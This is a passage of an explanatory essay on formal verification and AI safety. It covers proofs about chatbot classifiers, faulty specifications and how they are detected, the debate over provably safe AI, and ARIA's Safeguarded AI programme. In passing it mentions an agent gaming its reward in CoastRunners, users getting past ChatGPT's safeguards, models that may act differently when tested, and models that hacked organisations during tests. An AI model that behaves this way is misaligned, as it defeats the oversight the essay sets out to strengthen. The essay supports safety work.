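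The screen doesn't read words. A language model first turns each sentence into a point, given by 30 numbers, and is supposed to put sentences with similar meanings close together. The specification then comes from data:

1. Take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants automatically, by adding typing errors, changing or dropping words, and having a language model rephrase the sentence.
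3. Convert all of these sentences to points and draw the smallest box that contains them.
4. Require the network to recognise every point in the box as a question about identity.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 problems on these small sentence classifiers. The results apply to the boxes, so their value depends on which sentences the boxes contain.

Casadio and colleagues first tried tiny boxes of equal size around each sentence, without using any variants. For medical questions, a verifier verified 97.9% of the boxes. They then generated 11,209 variants of the questions, but the boxes contained only ten of them. This specification is close to vacuous because almost none of the infinitely many points it covers is a sentence that anyone would type.

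Larger boxes contain more variants but are harder to prove. At ten times the radius, the boxes contained 28% of the medical variants, but the same verifier could prove only 5% of the boxes. Boxes fitted to generated variants did better, containing 29% of the medical variants and 48% of the variants of questions about identity. Special training raised the share of boxes that a verifier could prove to 82% for the medical questions and 45% for the identity questions, and α,β-CROWN later proved 88% of the medical boxes. More than half of the rephrased identity questions were still outside every box, so no proof covered them.

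In a later experiment with more varied rephrasings, the proved boxes contained 71% of the medical variants and 22% of the identity ones. These figures may overstate how well the boxes cover questions from real users, which could easily fall outside them. The figures nearly equal the shares of boxes that the verifier proved, 73% and 22%, as one would expect if each box mostly contained the variants used to build it.

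Some boxes contain sentences from the wrong class. For example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about identity. If that sentence helps to define a box, the proof can succeed only if the network misclassifies it. To see how common such errors are, Casadio and colleagues generated 40,270 variants of sentences from the other class. At most 101 of them, including "You a chump" (a variant of "Are you a chump?"), were inside a proved box. These affected three of the 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%.

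For this screen, leaving out a question is much worse than including a stray sentence. A user who asks about something else and gets "I am a chatbot" is mildly annoyed. But if someone used the same method to prove that certain messages are safe to pass on, a stray sentence inside a box would be a dangerous message that the screen is proven to let through.

### Why search finds the gaps

A human programmer given an incomplete specification for a function called "max" would still write max, using the name and common sense to fill the gap. A synthesiser uses only the specification and the language it searches, so it can return any program that satisfies the specification, including one that doesn't compute the maximum.

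A more powerful search can therefore give a worse result. Suppose a synthesiser tries shorter programs first, using x, y, 0, 1, addition, ≥ and "if". With the incomplete specification it still finds the right program, "if x ≥ y then x else y", because no shorter program in that language meets the specification. Adding absolute values to the language changes the result. If "if-then-else" counts as one symbol, the right program has six symbols and |x| + |y| has five, so the synthesiser returns |x| + |y|, which the specification always allowed but the original language could not express.

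Counterexamples don't help, since the verifier looks for inputs that violate the specification and there are none. The same thing can happen with assumptions about the environment. Suppose a robot must keep visiting a room, on the assumption that the door keeps opening:

GF (door opens) → GF (robot is in the room).

If the door can't open while something blocks it, the robot can satisfy the specification by parking in front of the door forever, because that makes the assumption false and the whole formula true.

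Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal objective in a way its designers didn't intend. In a well-known case from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a network they had trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The training reward was the game's score, which players increase by hitting targets along the course. The network learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Like a formal specification, the score was exact and a computer could calculate it, but a high score didn't require winning the race.

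Language models fall somewhere between the programmer and the synthesiser. They have learned from code that people wrote, so they tend to write what a function's name suggests even when the specification permits something else. This probably explains why many programs in the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues were correct even though their specifications were faulty. However, training a model with a reward for every program the verifier accepts could weaken this tendency.

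### Checking the specification itself

The most direct check is to run the specification on examples of correct outputs, which it must accept, and wrong outputs, which it must reject. The incomplete specification for the maximum accepts 8 as the answer for 3 and 5, which reveals the fault. But it correctly rejects 4, so the check would miss the fault if every wrong output in the examples were too small.

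Xie, Pawagi and colleagues found the 60 incomplete specifications in VeriContest this way, so the expert reviewers had missed a fault in about 6% of the problems. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), another benchmark, *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), also showed that running specifications catches errors that a language model misses when it only reads them.

Some specifications can't be tested by running them on examples. Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote 1,007 VeriContest specifications for their own verifier and could validate 658 of them this way. Of the rest, 169 had test runs that couldn't finish, 134 contain a phrase like "for every number" that covers too many cases for a computer to go through, 44 had no examples, and two allow several right answers. An AI agent reviewed these instead, though only a sample of 20 in two of the groups, and found nothing wrong. These were translations of specifications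 that people had already reviewed, so the result is weak evidence of how often a new specification is wrong.

A *vacuity check* looks for proofs that don't depend on their conclusion. The version in *Beyond LLM Judge* replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The Fresnel example prompted this check, after a reviewing step had translated the formal statement back into ordinary language and judged it faithful. Comparing the wording is a weak test for a contradiction because each assumption can read well on its own.

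The reference check by Vempaty and colleagues is faster still, taking less than a hundredth of a second per component. It detects a proof with no postcondition, but does not detect a named condition that is always true.

Another approach, *mutation*, deliberately changes the program and checks whether the verifier rejects it. If "else y" is replaced with "else y + 1" in the correct program for the maximum, the incomplete specification still accepts the program, so it fails to distinguish a right program from a wrong one. Some changes, such as replacing x ≥ y with x > y, don't affect the answer, and somebody has to recognise these as false alarms.

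The table applies these checks to four faulty specifications of the maximum.

| Fault | Vacuity check | Right and wrong examples | Changing the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | caught | caught | caught |
| Contradictory precondition | caught | caught if the examples also test the precondition | caught |
| Last condition missing | missed | caught if some wrong answer is too large | caught if some change makes the answer too large |
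| Maximum specified, but the user wanted the number with the larger absolute value | missed | caught if the larger absolute value belongs to a negative number | missed |

The last row is the hardest case because the specification's only fault is that it describes a different function from the one the user wants. Only examples can reveal this, and only because they come from someone who knows what the user wants.

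Two people could also write the specification independently. A solver then searches for an input and an output that one version accepts and the other rejects. For the complete and incomplete specifications of the maximum, it might return x = 0, y = 0 and r = 1, and a person would decide which version is right. This catches slips but not a misunderstanding that both authors share, so two copies of the same language model would be a poor choice of authors.

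*AfterVibe* uses a related test for specifications in ordinary language. It counts a specification as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. The test reveals a gap in the specification when the new code behaves differently from the original. But if the model fills the gap from general knowledge, as it probably would for "max", the test passes despite the gap.

For neural networks, learning the specification from data can cover some of the variation that a pixel box leaves out. In a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, one network learns to slant handwritten digits the way real ones vary. The verifier then checks a classifier on every image that this first network can produce from a small range of settings. These images include slanted digits far outside any reasonable pixel box. However, the first network becomes part of the specification, so the proof doesn't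 cover any slant that network never learned.

Cleaning the data is another option, but the gain is uncertain. Casadio and colleagues removed variants whose points were too far from the original sentence's point. The share of identity boxes they could prove rose from 16% to 22%, but the number of boxes containing a stray sentence rose from one to three. The filter measures distance between points, so it can't detect a sentence that the language model mapped to the wrong place.

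The remaining method is human review, which every other method relies on at some point. Casadio and colleagues had two people judge 290 pairs of sentences. When a language model had rephrased an identity question, one reviewer judged that the new version belonged to the same class in 78% of cases, and the other in 70%. Across all the pairs, their agreement on this question was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Reviewing a formal specification is harder than comparing two short English sentences, because the reviewer has to imagine what the specification permits, and the definitions behind a large theorem can run to thousands of lines.

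### Goals with and without a checkable core

Some goals can be captured fairly well in a formal specification. *Memory safety* means, among other things, that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. For an array of n items, every index i must satisfy 0 ≤ i < n, whether the program is a game or banking software. Thousands of programs can use the same careful definition, so many people have reason to look for mistakes in it.

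Whether a specification is vacuous depends on the goal. In the HumanEval result, a proof without a postcondition is nearly worthless to someone who wants correct answers, but it is useful to someone who only wants a program that stops and never reads past the end of an array. Dafny checks these properties even when nobody writes a postcondition.

Access control also has a short central rule: "The system sends a file to a user only if the user has permission to read it." A program can check this on every request. The rule doesn't settle who should have permission, so a proof that the system follows it would still hold if an administrator gave everyone access to the payroll. But the permissions are a list that people can read and correct.

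Nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful or harmful answer. One of the questions that Casadio and colleagues use is "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The same reply could help one person and hurt another, depending on the drug, the dose and what else they take. A reviewer who knows all this can judge a single reply. Developers can use these judgements to train or test a system, but the judgements don't provide a general rule for judging other replies.

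Engineers can replace the goal with something easier to specify. The medical screen, for example, replaces "the chatbot must not give harmful medical advice" with "the chatbot must not answer medical questions". The new rule is much closer to being checkable, but it also prevents the chatbot from giving good medical advice. Even the simple-sounding disclosure rule has unclear cases. Casadio and colleagues wonder whether "what is your favorite food" should count as asking if the chatbot is human.

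A system can have both kinds of goal. An engineer might prove that an email assistant never opens a folder without permission, and use tests and human judgement to assess the quality of its replies. The proof would hold for every message, including any an attacker wrote, but it would not stop the assistant from sending a cruel or misleading reply from an account it has permission to use.

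## The dispute over proving AI systems safe in the physical world

A proof that an email assistant respects access rights concerns only software and a list of permissions. Some researchers also want proofs that powerful AI systems won't harm people even when they act through laboratories, drones and power grids. Others think such proofs can't be achieved for the dangers that matter most. The two sides disagree mainly about the environment model.

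### A proof before every dangerous action

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) aim to keep people in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check (one checker for ordinary mathematics is 300 lines of Python), so people could accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

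Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". The DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI programs.

The devices would enforce these rules through *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. The software counterpart is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it complies. Sensors would detect any tampering with the hardware, and the device would then erase its cryptographic keys.

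Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. They want networks to discover useful algorithms and AI to rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. They see no reason why this would reduce performance, because they think networks are powerful for how well they learn, not how they run. The evidence from MIPS and the control programs that Zhu and colleagues synthesised is less encouraging. But their forecast that AI would take over much of proof writing has held up well, as SafeJIT and the xv6 proof show.

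They also argue that this is the only path to AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property that can't be proved can be violated. A powerful enough AI might then find a way to violate it.

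If a machine is finite and has a complete formal description, any true safety property has a proof, because checking every reachable state counts as a proof. But that proof could be far too long to write down, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the machine is unsafe. The axioms also have to describe everything the machine affects. If they leave out how human lungs react to a virus, for example, a safety property may be unprovable for that reason alone.

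### Guarantees of different strengths

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brings several such proposals together. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia. Their scheme combines an environment model (which they call a world model), a safety specification and a verifier. The environment model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The specification sets the acceptable level of risk, which they think society should ideally decide by collective deliberation.

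Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't always require a proof that the system meets its specification. A proven upper limit on the probability of failure also counts. So can an estimate of that limit, if it is certain to converge to the right value with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

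| Component | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proven to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | 4: formal logic that uses some learned concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
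| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 5 for the environment model, no model is needed because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

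A proof can also take account of doubts about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. By their calculation, the real system then meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is about 96.5%. If ε is one in 10,000, it is less than 3%. The proof can't supply ε, so the guarantee depends on an estimate made by comparing the model with the world.

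### What a proof about a Mars lander covers

Critics of these proposals object that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers are physical. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to ensure that bugs wouldn't cause the onboard software to fail. This guarantee did not cover the parachute, the weather or a short circuit in the computer.

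About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for roughly a fifth of that risk. If so, eliminating every software bug would only reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Similarly, engineers use formal methods to check parts of the software in self-driving cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to use formal models, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. They also give an example from civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, so the example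 supports modelling the physical world more than proving theorems about it.

### Can a machine refuse to make harmful DNA?

Proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans would be much harder than proving properties of a lander's software. A sequence could encode a new virus, for example, or cause harm if someone inserted it into a human cell. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person might require simulating an entire body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms. They chose an unusually simple cell to keep the problem manageable, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

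The simulation would also need data about its starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and make a conservative allowance for uncertainty.

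Safety does not always require a full simulation. An engineer can show that a bridge will stand without tracking every atom, and a biologist can recognise smallpox without simulating a patient. But these judgements rely on experience with similar cases, and there may be none for a new sequence.

Narrower claims avoid most of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. A specification for the synthesiser might be

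for every order s and every listed sequence d,
if d occurs in s, the machine does not make s.

This is a rule about text, so a program can enforce it by comparing letters. Current tools could verify such a program without any model of the human body. The biological knowledge is in the list, which experts have to compile.

The narrower claim doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, including any that an AI system has just invented, which was the threat in Tegmark and Omohundro's example. The rule could also ban sequences similar to a listed one, but then experts have to define "similar", and the proof can't show that their definition separates harmful sequences from harmless ones. Dalrymple and colleagues make the broader claim too, in another example where an AI system verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The objections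 about biology apply to that example but not to the machine with a list.

Both versions also need a way to connect the proof to a physical machine. A buyer can't easily tell whether the synthesiser has defects or hidden changes that make it differ from the design in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that the device can detect every physically possible attack, but list this as a problem for future research. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

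### Moving the difficulty into the environment model

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. His main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that it moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the environment model matches the real world. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong and how likely it is.

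How much moving the problem helps depends on what the environment model has to contain. For the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance networks, the assumptions fit in a short list, so Julian and Kochenderfer could check what happens when a pilot responds late. A chatbot's answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, so the model would have to cover whoever reads the answer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust specification of harmful advice would need a very detailed environment model.

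Some proponents of safety proofs suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them, which avoids having to predict what a particular person will do. But if the set includes everything a reader could do with a system's answer, hardly any answer is provably harmless. If the set is smaller, someone has to justify leaving the other behaviours out.

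Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. But a model that is good enough to carry out one plan may be far too narrow to prove that no harmful plan can succeed. A burglar, for example, only has to know about one open window, while a proof that nobody can break in has to cover every window and door.

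Some of their practical suggestions reduce what the model has to cover. The verifier can check each output instead of the whole AI system, and a proof can cover a limited period, after which the system stops unless it passes verification again. If observations contradict the model, a backup controller can take over. A self-driving car can't just switch off, so the backup has to bring it safely to a stop. A limited period helps less with harms that take years to appear, such as the effects of a drug.

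Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a language model's weights are intractable, since even a small model has a few billion parameters. This fits the results of the 2026 verification competition, whose networks were all far smaller. He adds that proofs about real numbers are irrelevant to networks that use floating-point arithmetic, but Murray's results for normally trained networks suggest that this claim is too strong.

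Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He expects people to keep using machine learning because it will remain better at some tasks. He also thinks AI tools without goals of their own wouldn't stay that way, because someone could write a simple loop that asks a tool for the best next action and carries out its answer. A proof about the tool's code would not make those actions safe.

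### What the impossibility results rule out

*Provably safe systems* and its critics mostly disagree about what is practical, but some people think proofs of safety are impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it was safe. The paper quotes Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that safety proofs are impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them.

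By Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, we can take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if Q eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell us whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

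The theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right yes-or-no answer. It doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct, as Manna and Waldinger did with division, or a checker that can return "unknown". A system that blocks every program it can't prove safe will block some safe programs, but engineers can write programs whose safety is easy to prove.

Rice's theorem also depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. An image classifier always stops after a fixed number of operations, and on a real computer it has finitely many possible inputs. An algorithm could in principle check them all, so the obstacle to verifying the classifier is computing time.

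Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a more recent argument. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and a policy into one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. He proves that, for any sound formal system and every large enough n, the system can't prove any statement of the form

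P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose it could do so for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the x in that statement. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes very few digits to write. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the statement the program found.

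Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the verifier can't prove K(x) > n (that a case exceeds that complexity), but it doesn't need to prove this to check compliance. Suppose the policy is that a car's chosen speed must not exceed 30, and the car chooses 25 after receiving a camera image. The verifier only has to compare 25 with 30, however complex the image is. More generally, if a program can check whether a single case complies, the record of its calculation for a compliant case is a proof of compliance.

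Hasan doesn't reject proofs either. He recommends that each output come with a certificate of compliance, which resembles the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

### What became of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through *gatekeepers*, systems that check its outputs before they take effect.

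The programme has since cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research, and ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned call to fund applications that control physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple now advises the programme.

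The first target is now cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Good evidence suggests that this kind of proof can help. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But those proofs concerned the software, so they didn't rule out a helicopter crash.

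ARIA had published few results by the middle of 2026. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes. Until 1 July, ARIA was looking for teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and its plan describes the main toolkit as still under construction.

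The revised plan also acknowledges some of the critics' points. It treats as unsolved the question of how someone who receives a proof can know that it concerns the system in front of them. It predicts that people will have to audit specifications and assumptions especially carefully as AI takes over the proofs. Ammann suggests that the goal for scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, may have to be consistency instead of correctness.

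### Safety cases that rest on tests

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. SMIRK, the automatic emergency brake, has one. Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to make such a case from experiments, theory or both. A safety case can include a proof. For the DNA synthesiser, it might combine a proof about the program that checks orders with hardware inspections and an expert review of the list.

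Evidence that the most advanced AI models are safe comes mainly from tests. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described the usual practice as independent testing and *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Tests can support a numerical claim about failures, but only if conditions in use resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars become familiar. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

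Developers can combine several safeguards to get a lower estimated failure rate. If two detectors each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss one in a million. But if the detectors learned from the same data, they may well miss the same requests, and the true combined failure rate could be close to one in 1,000.

Governments are also building their oversight on tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports a speech of 12 October 2026 by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He said that Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed testing advanced models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government had previously blocked foreign testing bodies from such models. Narayan presented AI verification, in the broad sense of checking that AI complies with rules and standards, as something Britain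 could develop.

The European Commission has chosen a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to assess the cyber risks of advanced AI. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the work includes standardising adversarial tests and could lead to mandatory audits before release. Neither report mentions a requirement for formal proofs.

Testing itself can be dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine mentions several cases in which advanced models hacked organisations, including governments, during tests. Confining a model during a test is a much narrower goal than making it harmless, and parts of confinement are easy to specify. For example, engineers could prove that a firewall's software only allows connections to addresses on an approved list. This would limit where the model could send data, but would not stop it from misusing an approved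 connection.
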